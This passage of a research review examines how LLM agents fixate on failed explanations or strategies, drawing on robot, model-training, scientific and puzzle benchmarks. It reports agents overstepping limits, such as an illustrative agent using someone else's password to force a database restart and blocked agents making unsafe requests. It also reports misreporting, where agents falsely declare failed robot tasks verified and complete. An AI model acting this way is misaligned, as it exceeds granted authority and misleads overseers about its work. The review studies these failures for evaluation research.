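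An adjustment changes the details but keeps the hypothesis. Steps 5, 6 and 8 are all based on the hypothesis that the database is too busy, though they look different. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* found the same pattern in agents that replanned after a problem. The new plan typically changed the next action but kept the belief behind the loop, and the loop then came back in a different form.

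A strategy switch changes the explanation or the basic approach. In work that involves no diagnosis, the reader needs to define beforehand what counts as an approach. *What Is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (Lim, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that were training small language models. It defined a strategy as a training algorithm, a source of data and a sequence of training stages, so a new learning rate was an adjustment and a new algorithm was a switch. It counted only training that had started, so the scripts that one agent wrote for a different training method but never ran did not count as a switch.

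A discriminating test is an action whose expected result depends on whether the hypothesis or a rival is true. It can be as small as opening the load monitor. The first action on a new hypothesis, such as step 10, is a strategy switch and can also be a discriminating test.

The label "riskier action" applies when the agent uses more force or exceeds its authority, and it takes priority over the other labels. In step 9, the agent still assumes the database is overloaded, but labeling the step an adjustment would hide the agent's use of someone else's password. The step counts as a riskier action even though the database refused the restart, because the agent attempted it. Chen and colleagues also count refused requests.

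An agent can hand over a task too early or too late. At step 2 a handover would have been too early, because the agent could identify the wrong address without help. By step 12 a handover was necessary, because only an administrator could add the account.

### When persistence is reasonable

At 44 percent, overload may still be the likeliest single explanation, because the other 56 percent is divided among several rivals. Whether to stay with it also depends on costs. Suppose another attempt under the current hypothesis succeeds with probability $P_A$ and costs $c_A$, while switching to the best rival succeeds with probability $P_B$ and costs $c_B$. If the agent will try the other option when the first one fails, the expected costs are

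$$\text{stay first: } c_A+(1-P_A)\,c_B, \qquad \text{switch first: } c_B+(1-P_B)\,c_A$$

Staying is cheaper when

$$\frac{P_A}{c_A} > \frac{P_B}{c_B}$$

Suppose another attempt at the current hypothesis takes two tool calls, and switching to the best alternative takes six because the agent must read unfamiliar code. The current hypothesis has a 44 percent chance of being right, the alternative has a 30 percent chance, and a repair is equally likely to work under whichever explanation is right. Dividing each probability by the number of calls gives 0.22 for staying and 0.05 for switching, so the agent should stay. After the second result, the current hypothesis falls to 14 percent and the alternative rises to about 47 percent. The values are then 0.07 and 0.08, which slightly favors switching.

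Another attempt can therefore be justified even after a rival hypothesis has become more likely, if switching would take a lot of work. That doesn't excuse the agent in the transcript, because comparing the two addresses took one call. Possible damage also matters. If a retry might lock an account or corrupt records, that risk matters far more than the effort of making the call.

### What each type looks like

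"This and only this" fixation appears as a stretch of adjustments and repeats after the evidence point, as in steps 5 to 8. *LEAF* records an example in which a robot had to put cubes into boxes, one of which had a nearly invisible lid. On a retry, the model controlling the robot, Claude Opus 5.5, ordered the gripper down to 4.5 centimeters, but it stopped at 6.1. The model concluded that the cube had touched the front wall of the box and moved the cube inward. The gripper then stopped at the same height again, which a wall would hardly explain. The model next decided that the cube was resting on the floor of the box, and spent its remaining calls on small sideways corrections.

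In "everything but this" fixation, the agent may switch strategies several times and appear to search with an open mind, but it never takes an action that could reveal the true cause. The agent in the invented case might have moved from overload to a fault in the batching code and then to a corrupt record, without ever checking the address. A reader can identify this pattern only after learning the true cause. Each explanation also needs its own evidence point, because dropping an explanation after a fair test is good practice.

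"Everything is okay" fixation is easy to miss because the agent may take almost no actions after the evidence point, so the reader has to compare the final report with the last results. In one run of the task with the lid, Opus 5.5 described the cubes as "all resting flat and verified" when both blue ones were on top of the lid.

### Measures

The share of decisive choices repeated describes how often an agent retries with the choice that has just caused a failure:

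$$R=\frac{\text{retries that keep the choice behind the last failure}}{\text{all retries after a failure caused by that choice}}$$

In the invented transcript, the decisive choice is the address. The agent runs the job seven times, and five of the six retries keep the old address, so $R$ is 83 percent. The denominator should contain only retries, because on a first attempt the agent has no earlier failure to learn from. For the task with the lid, *LEAF* instead counts how often agents removed the lid in all 36 attempts, including first attempts.

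Lim and colleagues define the strategy switch rate as the share of steps from one attempt to the next at which the strategy changed. With $T$ attempts there are $T-1$ such steps:

$$\rho=\frac{\text{attempts whose strategy differs from the previous attempt's}}{T-1}$$

Here it is one in six, or 17 percent. In this transcript $R$ and $\rho$ add up to 100 percent because the only switch also changed the decisive choice. In "everything but this" fixation both can be high, because the agent changes its explanation but keeps the old address.

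Missing labels can make switching look rarer than it is. Lim and colleagues found 38 changes of data source among 3,557 pairs of consecutive training runs, or 1.1 percent. But they could identify the source in only 1,401 pairs, and the rate among those was 2.7 percent.

The number of actions after the evidence point, and the share of the remaining steps they use, come from Chen and colleagues. With $B$ as the limit on steps,

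$$N_{\text{post}}=\text{valid tool calls after } t^*, \qquad S=\frac{N_{\text{post}}}{B-t^*}$$

If the agent is limited to 20 steps, the seven calls it makes after step 4 use 7 of the remaining 16 steps, or 44 percent. Two of those calls, steps 10 and 11, were good work, so the labels are needed to tell how much of the count was fixation. The count alone measures only how long the agent continued.

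The number of tests completed per hypothesis catches vagabonding. For $n$ hypotheses, where $m_h$ is the number of different discriminating tests the agent completed for hypothesis $h$,

$$M=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{h=1}^{n} m_h$$

The agent tested overload at steps 2 and 4 and the address at steps 10 and 11, so $M$ is 2. A vagabonding agent would have a high switch rate and an $M$ of about 1 or less. Repeated tests are not counted, as in Rudolph's study of residents.

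The gain from retained history compares agents that remember their earlier attempts with fresh copies that don't. If $A_k$ is the share of tasks solved within $k$ attempts, then

$$\Delta_{\text{hist}}=A_k^{\text{history}}-A_k^{\text{memory-free}}$$

Unlike the other measures, this one requires running the agent again.

### Three controls

The first control is to tell the agent the cause, which shows whether it could have done the task. In the invented case, researchers would give a fresh copy the same job and tell it that the address is out of date. If it still fails, better diagnosis alone would not have been enough. *LEAF* starts fresh agents after the same failed first attempts and gives them different amounts of information about what went wrong. It also checks each task in advance by confirming that a scripted program given the hidden cause succeeds and a second one without it fails.

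A single rerun is not enough to identify fixation. When *LEAF* repeated a restart with the same information, the outcome was the same in 54 of 60 pairs of runs for Opus 5.5, but in only 52 of 72 for the weaker Sonnet 5.5.

Retrying without memory of the failure tests whether a later success was luck. After the same failed first attempt, the task must return to its starting state, and some copies of the agent retry with the history while others retry without it. If the copies without history succeed as often as the others, remembering the failure gave no measurable benefit. If they succeed more often, the agent may be sticking to its first idea because of the history. If they all start by blaming overload, that would suggest the model favors this explanation by default. Copies without history don't know that anyone has failed, so part of any gain from history may come from that knowledge alone.

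Faults that clear on retry test whether an agent persists when it should. If every fault were permanent, an agent that hands over at the first error would look suitably cautious. In one condition, Chen and colleagues made two calls fail before the agent's working environment recovered. In another, the calls kept failing with the same error message. The agent could not tell which fault it faced until the third call, so the researchers placed the evidence point for the permanent fault at the third failure in a row. This threshold applies only to their experiment, since a real outage may last longer and still clear.

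### Rules, model judges and human coders

Fixed rules take little compute and give the same answer every time, which let Chen and colleagues label 19,371 transcripts. Some of the rules' errors are trivial. One rule sometimes treated the period at the end of a sentence as part of a file name, and a check of 642 reports that had failed the rule found nine wrongly rejected for this reason. More seriously, rules compare wording, so they can't determine whether two commands express the same idea. After a permanent loss of the working environment, Claude Haiku 4.5 made 74 further calls on average. Only 5.9 percent were exact repeats, but the rule doesn't show how many of the others were new approaches.

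Model judges can read for meaning, but they are more reliable on concrete questions. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compared their answers with the majority view of three people on 200 cases. The judges agreed well with the people on whether a coding agent had read a file, for example, but less well when they had to follow all of its actions through a long log. Identifying fixation requires this kind of tracking, as well as a judgement about the agent's reasoning. In *Grounded Deliberations Help Multi-Robot Teams Collaborate on High-Stakes Tasks* (2026), two model judges gave the same answer on "wrong reasoning" in 80 percent of cases, which was only slightly better than the agreement expected by chance.

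Cohen's kappa is the usual correction for chance. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance,

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

The two judges had a kappa of 0.17. Kappa corrects agreement for chance, so 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. The correction matters most for rare events. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a human coder passed 90 of 100 transcripts on one question, and a model judge agreed with the coder on 77 percent, with a kappa of 0.142. A judge that passed every transcript would have agreed on 90 percent, with a kappa of 0. Riskier actions are rare in most transcripts, so raw agreement alone is weak evidence that a study's labels for them are reliable.

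How much a judge sees also affects its labels. In *iOSWorld* (2026), a judge that scored each screenshot of a phone agent's work separately was more lenient and agreed less with people than one that saw the whole sequence. But a judge who knows how a run ended may find early warnings more obvious than they were. A reasonable compromise is to hide the later steps while the judge marks the evidence point and show the full transcript for the other labels.

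Even with the full transcript, a model can confuse the order of events. Chen and colleagues used a model to check the reports that agents wrote when handing over. It sometimes rejected a correct statement that the environment was unavailable, because a command had worked before the failure. They left those scores out of their results. Ríos-García and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to label transcripts from three models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 itself, so the labels may favor its own way of reasoning.

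Human coders did better in *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving*. Two people coded each case independently, and their kappas were 0.72 to 0.77 for both the type of failure and the step at which the decisive failure emerged. But the main round took about 620 person-hours for 150 issues, or just over four hours each. The coders also knew that every case had ended in failure, which may have made early mistakes look more decisive.

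In a large collection of transcripts, rules can find exact repeats and known kinds of riskier action, and a model can propose labels for hypotheses and strategy switches. Two people should independently code a sample that includes some successful runs before anyone relies on the model's labels for the rest.

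## How often agents keep a failed explanation or strategy

Published rates at which agents correct a failed explanation or strategy range from almost zero to about 90%. The rates depend on the model, on how clearly a result counts against its explanation, and on whether the researchers studied successful runs, failed runs or both. The best-controlled evidence comes from *LEAF*, a November 2026 benchmark in which agents operate a simulated robot arm. *LEAF* built the cause of failure into each task, so researchers could tell an agent the cause and see what changed.

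### Forty robot tasks with hidden traps

The designers distinguish slips from traps. A slip is a small error of execution, such as a missed grasp, and repeating the action usually fixes it. In a trap, the sensible first strategy fails every time. In one task the agent must unlock a box, but the key stalls when turned clockwise and works only counterclockwise. In another, a card lying flat on a board is too thin for the gripper to pinch, so the agent has to slide it to the edge first.

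Thirty-four tasks have one main trap each: a hidden offset in the arm's movements, a disturbance the agent must undo, a strategy that is physically impossible, a misleading shape, or a hidden property such as weight or friction. Six longer tasks combine several traps. Each task comes in three versions, so each model completes 120 runs.

The agent receives camera images and position readings after every movement, but no verdict until it declares the task finished or uses up its budget. It then gets up to two more attempts. Most tasks return to their starting state between attempts, but in six tasks about repairing a disturbance, the agent has to continue from the state its previous attempt left behind.

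The table converts the published percentages into numbers of runs. The last column shows the share of runs with an error that still succeeded.

| Model | No error | Repaired during first attempt | Solved on second or third attempt | Never solved | Recovered |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-6 Astra | 8 | 52 | 44 | 16 | 86% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18 | 39 | 42 | 21 | 79% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 6 | 51 | 33 | 30 | 74% |
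| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 4 | 28 | 33 | 55 | 53% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0 | 9 | 20 | 91 | 24% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0 | 9 | 15 | 96 | 20% |

GPT-6 Astra solved 104 of the 120 versions (86.7 percent), although it made an error in all but eight runs. Many of those errors were slips, so the last column overstates how often an agent gave up a wrong explanation. Some retries also succeed by luck. On the tasks that reset, retrying with fresh copies that had no memory of the failure raised GPT-6 Astra's success rate from 45 to 62 percent.

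### What changed when agents knew the cause

To separate diagnosis from skill, the researchers gave fresh copies of three models different amounts of information about a failed first attempt. The eight tasks involved misleading shapes or hidden physical properties. The researchers allowed one retry and ran the whole comparison twice.

| Information about the failure | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Sonnet 5.5 |
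|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The attempt failed | 43% | 29% | 28% |
| Also the measured distance from the goal | 53% | 50% | 25% |
| Also the hidden cause | 93% | 71% | 61% |
| Also a repair known to work | 83% | 86% | 58% |

Opus 5.5 recovered in 13 of 30 retries when it didn't know the cause of the failure and in 28 when it did. Most of its earlier failures came from not identifying the cause, because it could carry out the repair in nearly every case once it knew. Sonnet 5.5 still failed in about two fifths of retries when it knew the cause. It held the object on its first grasp only 30 percent of the time, against 68 percent for Opus 5.5, so better diagnosis alone would not have been enough. Comparisons down a column are safer than comparisons across a row because the models started from different sets of failures.

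In 51 percent of the attempts where GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 missed the cause, they blamed a slip in execution and kept the same strategy, changing only the speed, force or distance. In another 33 percent, they treated the odd result as a normal feature of the scene and also kept the strategy.

The improvement doesn't prove that the agents still held their old explanation, because an agent that had given it up and found nothing better would also benefit from being told the answer. In the task with the nearly invisible lid, the hint was that a cube released over the box stops on the lid. This corrected the diagnosis, but it also revealed the lid, which the agent had overlooked.

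### Repeated choices on four hard tasks

The agents' retries provide more direct evidence of fixation. For four of the hard tasks, the researchers identified the physical choice that decided whether an attempt could succeed, and checked how often GPT-6 Astra, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash changed that choice between attempts.

In the task with the lid, no agent removed it in any of 36 attempts (four models, three versions, three attempts each). When Opus 5.5 knew the cause, it succeeded in three of four runs. The lid is hard to see, but the gripper stopped early, which was evidence of an obstruction.

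In two other tasks, the failure was obvious. In one, the agent must take a card from a shelf. One end of the card is weighted, and if the agent slides that end out first, the card tips and falls. After such a fall, GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 slid out the same end again in 10 of 11 retries. An agent choosing at random would do so about half the time. The 11 retries come from at most six runs, so they are not independent, but they suggest that the agents repeated their choice despite clear evidence against it.

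The other task is to stack four boxes, one of them an empty carton that buckles under load, and put a cup on top. After a collapse, the next attempt collapsed again in 15 of 17 cases. This is weaker evidence of fixation than it looks. The carton is safe only at the top of the pile, so an agent that shuffled the boxes at random would crush it again three times in four, or about 13 times in 17. Some of the 15 may have been agents that changed the order without working out which box was weak. According to the researchers, though, agents typically adjusted their speed or the position of a box without changing the decisive choice.

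In the fourth task, the agent must choose a box that fits a phone whose clear end caps make it longer than it looks. GPT-6 Astra chose correctly in four of eight attempts, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 each did so in two of nine, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in none of nine. In six other runs, Opus 5.5 had information about the cause and succeeded every time.

These results are compatible with GPT-6 Astra's 86.7 percent success rate because the four tasks supply only 12 of its 120 runs. It could have failed all 12 and still solved 90 percent of the benchmark. The repetition in about 90 percent of retries occurred on two difficult tasks, so it is not a general rate. On tasks where the first strategy cannot work, such as the stalled key, GPT-6 Astra succeeded on the first attempt 92 percent of the time. When a key will not turn one way, the natural next step is to turn it the other way, but a card could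 fall because of a bad grip, too much speed or a hidden weight.

### False reports of success

"Everything is okay" fixation was common in the lid and phone tasks, where failure was hardest to see. Agents reported success after 85 percent of their failed attempts at these tasks. GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 had noticed something odd in 69 percent of these false reports and explained it as normal. Agents looked at the scene again after the last release in only 14 percent of them. GPT-6.1-Sol had a much lower rate of false completion claims across all 40 tasks, 22 percent.

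Agents also lost track of steps they had finished. In the 13 tasks for which the evaluator logged separate steps, later actions undid an earlier step in 36 percent of attempts by Opus 5.5 and in about half of those by GPT-6 Astra and Sonnet 5.5. The agents restored everything in at most a third of the attempts in which this happened. They seldom rechecked a step after marking it done. This is closer to a failure to gather evidence than to fixation, but it leads to the same wrong final report.

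Opus 5.5 helped the researchers label the causes of failure and the false claims, including its own. People reviewed all the labels.

### Strategy lock-in when agents train models

Each attempt at training a language model can take hours, longer than a robot's retry. Lim and colleagues studied 1,338 transcripts from PostTrainBench, a benchmark that gives an agent ten hours on one graphics processor to improve a small language model's score on a given test. The agent got as far as training in 900 of them. Lim and colleagues could compare 3,557 pairs of consecutive training runs, and the strategy changed in 74 of those pairs, or 2.1 percent. Of these changes, 38 were to the data source, 35 to the training algorithm, and one to the training stages.

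If each of the 900 agents had switched strategy exactly once, the switch rate would have been about 25 percent. That is a more useful comparison than 100 percent, because no sensible agent would change strategy after every run. All 35 changes of algorithm occurred in 16 transcripts, so at most 55 of the 900 transcripts, or 6 percent, contain any recorded switch.

The first strategy depended heavily on the agent. Claude Code, Anthropic's scaffold for coding agents, began by retraining all of the model's parameters in 72 percent of the cases that Lim and colleagues could classify. Codex CLI, OpenAI's equivalent, began in 90 percent of cases by training only a small add-on, which takes less compute. This difference held for every combination of test and base model, so the agents seem to have chosen their first strategy more by default than by analyzing the task.

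Whether the models abandoned that first strategy also varied. The table compares a test of correct tool use, on which the trained models did fairly well, with a mathematics competition, on which they scored close to zero. Scores range from 0 to 1.

| Scaffold | Tool-use score | Switches | Mathematics score | Switches |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Code | 0.860 | 0 of 171 | 0.049 | 14 of 132 |
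| Codex CLI | 0.573 | 0 of 67 | 0.009 | 3 of 120 |
| OpenCode | 0.372 | 0 of 195 | 0.018 | 1 of 196 |

Agents in Claude Code kept strategies that were working and switched more often when a strategy was failing, as they should. Agents in OpenCode, an open-source scaffold, hardly ever switched in either case. The two scaffolds also ran different models, so the table can't show whether the scaffold or the model caused the difference.

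In a smaller experiment, Lim and colleagues gave Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, a second copy of the same model as an evaluator. The evaluator examined each trained model on request and suggested what to do next. The main agent adopted all 22 suggestions that fit its strategy and none of the 21 that would have changed it. On a programming test, the evaluator recommended reinforcement learning in 11 of 14 reviews. The agent wrote scripts for reinforcement learning but launched 14 variants of its original method instead.

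The contrast is large, but it comes from one run of each of three tests. Lim and colleagues counted a suggestion again each time the evaluator repeated it, so the 21 refusals represent far fewer separate decisions. The two kinds of suggestion also require different amounts of effort. Changing a learning rate takes one line of code, whereas setting up reinforcement learning may take hours.

### When it was reasonable to stay

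Time changes what a sensible agent would do. Suppose the agent has $T$ hours left, expects to gain $g_A$ points an hour with its present strategy and $g_B$ with another, and needs $s$ hours to set up the other. Switching gives the larger expected gain when

$$g_B\,(T-s) > g_A\,T, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \frac{g_B}{g_A} > \frac{T}{T-s}$$

If a new strategy takes two hours to set up and eight hours remain, it has to improve the score a third faster than the old one to do as well by the end. With three hours left, it has to improve the score three times as fast. An agent can therefore be right to refuse a better strategy late in a run. The calculation assumes that the agent keeps its best earlier model, so a failed switch wastes time but doesn't lower the score.

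In one Claude Code run, keeping the same method helped. Four successive versions of it raised the score on a test of school mathematics from 0.10 to 0.65 in the first four hours. Switching methods during that period would have interrupted steady progress.

The agent's persistence in the programming run described above is harder to defend. The agent had logged that its method had stopped improving at 102 to 103 of 164 problems, and the evaluator had advised it to abandon that method. By then $g_A$ was close to zero, so switching to even a slow alternative could have been worthwhile if enough time remained. Lim and colleagues also interrupted three runs and told the agent to switch. Each of these runs finished ahead of the one the agent continued on its own with the same time left, by up to 17.44 points.

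Lim and colleagues describe five switches that agents made on their own, with mixed results. One raised a model's win rate on a writing test from about 8 to 16.7 percent, and another made a model perform worse. The other three brought small gains, in one case a single extra problem out of 30. Agents may switch only when they are already doing badly, so these cases don't show how well earlier switches would have worked.

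The 2.1 percent figure is therefore good evidence that these agents rarely changed strategy, but it is not a fixation rate, because Lim and colleagues did not mark an evidence point in each transcript and some of the other 97.9 percent were good decisions. The evaluator experiment also used an older model, because Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Fable 5 either gave unstable results in preliminary runs or had been trained on the test questions.

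### Scientific agents and refuted hypotheses

In scientific work, an agent can directly encounter evidence against its hypothesis. Ríos-García and colleagues ran agents more than 25,000 times in eight scientific domains. Some tasks followed a known procedure, such as simulating a material. Others required the agent to work out an unknown, such as which metals were dissolved in a sample. In that task, the agent chose reagents and watched for color changes or solid deposits, with only a limited amount of sample.

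In a sample of the transcripts, the researchers found that an agent revised a belief after a result refuted it in 26 percent. They found no change of belief in 71 percent, and an agent ran several independent tests of one hypothesis in only 7 percent.

It would be wrong to conclude that agents ignored refutations in the other 74 percent. The denominator is all the transcripts in the sample, including those in which no result refuted anything. If $r$ is the share of transcripts that contained a refutation, then the share of those in which the agent revised a belief is

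$$\frac{0.26}{r}$$

If half of the transcripts contained a refutation, agents revised their hypothesis in 52 percent of those transcripts; if all did, the rate was 26 percent. The share without a refutation could be large, because in 53 percent of transcripts the agent stated a hypothesis without designing a test for it, and an untested hypothesis cannot be refuted. Failing to test a hypothesis is also poor scientific practice, but it differs from keeping an explanation after a test has gone against it.

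The three models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, all much less capable than those of late 2026. The researchers analyzed only transcripts from a scaffold that makes the agent write out its reasoning. On 25 transcripts, their annotating model's labels agreed with human judgments 95.7 percent of the time, slightly more often than two people agreed with each other. That supports the labels, though 25 transcripts is a small sample for eight domains and three models.

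Smaller studies show how hard it is to tell whether an agent is right to keep a hypothesis. In *Evaluating Inquiry Learning in LLM-Based Agents* (2026), agents explicitly repeated a hypothesis in up to 44 percent of transcripts, with the highest rate coming from Qwen-32B, a fairly small model, working without guidance. Repeating a hypothesis is harmless if the evidence still supports it. In *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, the agent gave each hypothesis a starting probability and never overturned one that it had rated above 0.7. Its first guesses may have been good, or it may have failed to revise bad ones. To find out which, researchers would need to include false hypotheses that the agent rates highly.

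*Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) tests agents that answer questions by searching for documents. When given a wrong hypothesis, some models retrieved less of the evidence against it. Others retrieved the evidence but opened fewer of the documents, or read them and still answered incorrectly. Strictly, only agents that read the evidence and still answer incorrectly are fixated, but a wrong hypothesis can do harm earlier by steering the search.

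### Failed runs, successful runs and human players

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* covers only failed runs, in which agents rarely acted on evidence that they had made an error. They responded to trouble in 34 of the 95 runs, usually by retrying or replanning, but no response fully removed the error. An agent that had fully removed its error would probably have succeeded, and its run would have been left out of the sample. The figures therefore describe how failures unfold but can't show how often agents correct themselves.

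*How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (Liu, Warrier and colleagues, 2026) selected in the opposite direction. It compared people and agents on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games in which players have to discover the rules and the goal without instructions. People thought aloud as they played, and for the agents the researchers used published reasoning and notes. They counted a wrong belief as an error only if the player had accepted it, so they excluded tentative guesses.

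| | People | Agents |
|---|---:|---:|
| Successful transcripts | 144 | 119 |
| Wrong conclusions about the rules | 15 | 593 |
| Later corrected | 11 (73%) | 451 (76%) |
| Failed attempts at a goal or subgoal | 1,002 | 822 |
| Later recovered | 916 (91%) | 728 (89%) |

These agents corrected most of their mistakes, at about the same rate as people. This is the strongest evidence that agents don't usually fixate on a wrong idea. It is weak evidence that agents and people are equally flexible, because the human rate is based on only 15 errors. People corrected 11 of them, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 48 to 89 percent.

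Agents had five wrong conclusions per transcript and people had one in every ten transcripts, but part of this gap may also come from how the two express themselves. Agents write down claims about the rules that a researcher can check, while people may not voice every change in their understanding. People said 79 times that they did not understand a rule and offered no explanation, compared with 29 times for agents.

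Choosing successful transcripts biases the sample toward correction, because a player who never gives up a crucial mistake cannot finish the game. This bias is probably moderate for Schema and OPINE-World, two of the three scaffolds compared, because only 6 of their 75 runs failed. The choice of scaffold matters more. Schema builds a working model of the game in code, and OPINE-World tests hypotheses and replays earlier moves to check them. GPT-6 Astra, which is not in the table, finished all 25 games with one scaffold but only 12 through the benchmark's standard interface. The 76 percent figure therefore applies to agents that had considerable help noticing their mistakes.

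Even in these successful runs, agents left 142 wrong conclusions uncorrected, so an agent can keep a false belief and still reach its goal. Agents also gave up correct beliefs. With the standard interface, GPT-6 Astra correctly recognized 221 rules but later gave up 55 of them.

A fairer way to measure recovery is to continue the same run many times from the same point. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) does this with coding agents. One agent was investigating a spacing fault in the charting program matplotlib. After it had read the relevant part of the code, 9 of 32 continuations succeeded. At the next step, it wrongly decided that the fault must be in a different part and ran a file search. The search itself was harmless, but none of the 32 continuations from that point recovered from the wrong idea behind it and succeeded.

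In another case, involving a bug in the mathematics program SymPy, the agent pursued a wrong explanation and its chance of success fell gradually over about twenty steps. Early on, 20 of 32 continuations still succeeded. A wrong hypothesis can ruin an attempt at once or remain correctable for a long time, and two cases are too few to tell which is more common.

### Choices without written reasoning

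Written reasoning may help an agent revise a belief or rationalize it. In *Comparative reversal learning reveals rigid adaptation in LLMs under non-stationary uncertainty*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) tested models without written reasoning. The models chose between two planets 250 times, answering with a single letter. One planet gave a reward 80 percent of the time and the other 20 percent, and these odds changed without warning, sometimes to 50 percent for both. The prompt listed every previous choice and its result.

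Staying after a loss can be right in this task. Suppose a model is 90 percent sure it has the better planet, or odds of 9 to 1. A loss is four times as likely on the worse planet, so one loss lowers the odds to 2.25 to 1 and a second lowers them to 0.56 to 1. If the only uncertainty is which planet pays 80 percent, a sensible player stays after one loss and leaves after two.

The table shows the results when the odds changed in a fixed order. The last column counts choices of the old planet after the other planet became the better one. The human data come from a comparison group.

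| | Switched after a loss | Wins out of 250 | Further choices of the old planet |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4% | 84 | 19.6 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 24% | 126 | 7.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 24% | 120 | 7.3 |
| People | 50% | 137 | 2.9 |

Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5.2 stayed with the losing option for about seven choices, which at those odds meant roughly six losses. They should have switched sooner, according to the calculation. DeepSeek-V3.2 hardly responded to losses at all. A player who tossed a coin would win 125 times on average, so under this schedule one model did much worse than chance and the other two did about as well.

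When the odds changed in a random order, all three models won more often but also appeared more rigid. Part of this apparent rigidity may come from how Wang and colleagues measure it. Their measure counts choices of the planet that was better before, but in a random order that planet can become the better one again, and staying with it would then be correct.

The experiment is useful because it isolates how models respond to losses, but it does not represent an agent's usual work well. The models could not write down a hypothesis, run a test or investigate why a choice had failed. They were also not the strongest models of late 2026.

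An earlier experiment, *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), gave models much better feedback. Claude 3.7 and several Llama models could retry questions up to ten times. After each wrong answer, another model that knew the solution explained the error without revealing the answer. Scores rose quickly over the first two to four rounds, then leveled off below the level the researchers calculated for a model that made full use of the feedback. On competition mathematics, even the best models stayed 15 to 25 percent below that level.

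For the two versions of Claude 3.7, the researchers attributed 63 to 100 percent of the errors remaining after ten rounds to resistance to good feedback, depending on the test. These percentages cover only the unsolved questions, so they don't measure how often the models resisted feedback overall. Fixation was easier to see on the multiple-choice questions, where a model could have eliminated the options one by one but often returned to the same one or two after learning that they were wrong.

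These 2025 models answered questions without tools. The results show that the problem predates current agents and can persist even when someone explains the mistake, but they don't show how often it happens now.

### How the answer varies by task and model

The strongest agents of late 2026 usually change course when retrying takes little effort, the failure is obvious and the result suggests an alternative. The robot tasks with a blocked first strategy and the ARC-AGI-3 games support this, though the game results depend on scaffolds that help agents check their beliefs.

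The same agents are much less reliable when a failure has an innocent explanation, such as a careless grip or a cube that seems to have reached the floor of its box. On the hardest robot tasks, they repeated the decisive choice in most retries. Agents that knew the cause usually succeeded, which is good evidence that this happens, but the evidence on how often it happens is limited to a handful of tasks.

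In long projects where each attempt takes a lot of resources, agents rarely change strategy. The transcripts of model training firmly establish this for the agents that produced them, but they don't show how many of the decisions to keep a strategy were mistakes. The clearest mistakes were decisions to continue after an agent had recorded that its method was no longer improving.

Agents sometimes ignore or explain away evidence in open-ended scientific work and debugging, but no study gives a reliable rate for current models. Ríos-García and colleagues tested older models, and the coding evidence is mostly individual cases and collections of failures.

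Weaker models recover from errors far less often. In the robot tasks, GPT-5.6-Sol recovered in 20 percent of the runs in which it made an error, and GPT-6 Astra recovered in 86 percent. Part of that gap comes from skill with the robot arm, as it did for Sonnet 5.5, so a low success rate alone doesn't show that a model is more fixated.

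## When blocked agents take riskier actions

Agents that use more resources after a failure are not necessarily the ones that exceed their authority. When researchers put a lasting obstacle in the way of a coding task, Claude Haiku 4.5 used up its budget in 90 percent of runs but made an unsafe request in fewer than 1 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol never used up its budget but made unsafe requests in 4 percent of runs.

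### Investing more in a failing division

Psychologists study escalation of commitment with an investment game. Players put money into one division of a company, learn how it performed, and then divide a second sum between that division and another. Money already spent should not affect the second decision, because players cannot recover it. But people are most likely to keep investing when they chose the division themselves and it is failing.

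*Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025) tested o4-mini, an OpenAI model from April 2025, on this game. Playing a finance executive, the model chose a division to receive $10 million and later divided another $20 million. According to the prompt, its job depended on sound judgment. The model gave the division it had chosen $4.65 million on average if that division had done badly, and $14.41 million if it had done well. When a predecessor had made the bad choice, the model gave the failing division slightly more, $5.18 million. Responsibility for the choice therefore made the model give less, the opposite of its effect on people.

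The model also advised an executive who had made the first investment, and it never supported a plan to put more money into a failing division. This is weak evidence of good judgment because the other results are puzzling. After good results, the model reportedly supported 85.8 percent of plans to move money away from the successful division and only 5.6 percent of plans to reinvest in it, though it had favored successful divisions when it was the investor. Either its advice was inconsistent or the published categories are mislabeled.

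Two copies of o4-mini exchanged three rounds of messages about a failing investment before deciding what to do. When the prompt described them as equals, 249 of 251 pairs (99.2 percent) escalated. When one was the executive and the other only an adviser, 115 of 249 pairs (46.2 percent) did. A single model in the same position never gave the failing division more than $8 million of the $20 million, so discussion seems to have made a difference.

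It is less clear how much money the pairs put into the failing division. Barkett and colleagues list the average share given to one division as 0.462 for the unequal pairs and 0.992 for the equal ones, but these are the same numbers as the escalation rates. Their overall average of 0.487 is also too low for two groups of nearly equal size with those averages.

### A role with a personal stake

In their last experiment, Barkett and colleagues had the model play a finance executive with strong reasons to persist. The executive had championed one division for more than twenty years, but it was now declining while another grew. The executive also held stock options that depended on the declining division, feared dismissal, was going through a divorce and had a child's college fees to pay. When asked to divide $50 million, the model gave the declining division 69 percent on average, and at least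 60 percent in nearly every trial.

This result is weaker evidence of escalation of commitment than it looks, because past investment was only one of the character's reasons to fund the division. An executive with stock options in a division might fund it out of self-interest, even knowing that the company would lose money. Barkett and colleagues did not test a version in which the character had the same career but no options, or had options in the growing division, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of loyalty to an old decision from that of a conflict of interest.

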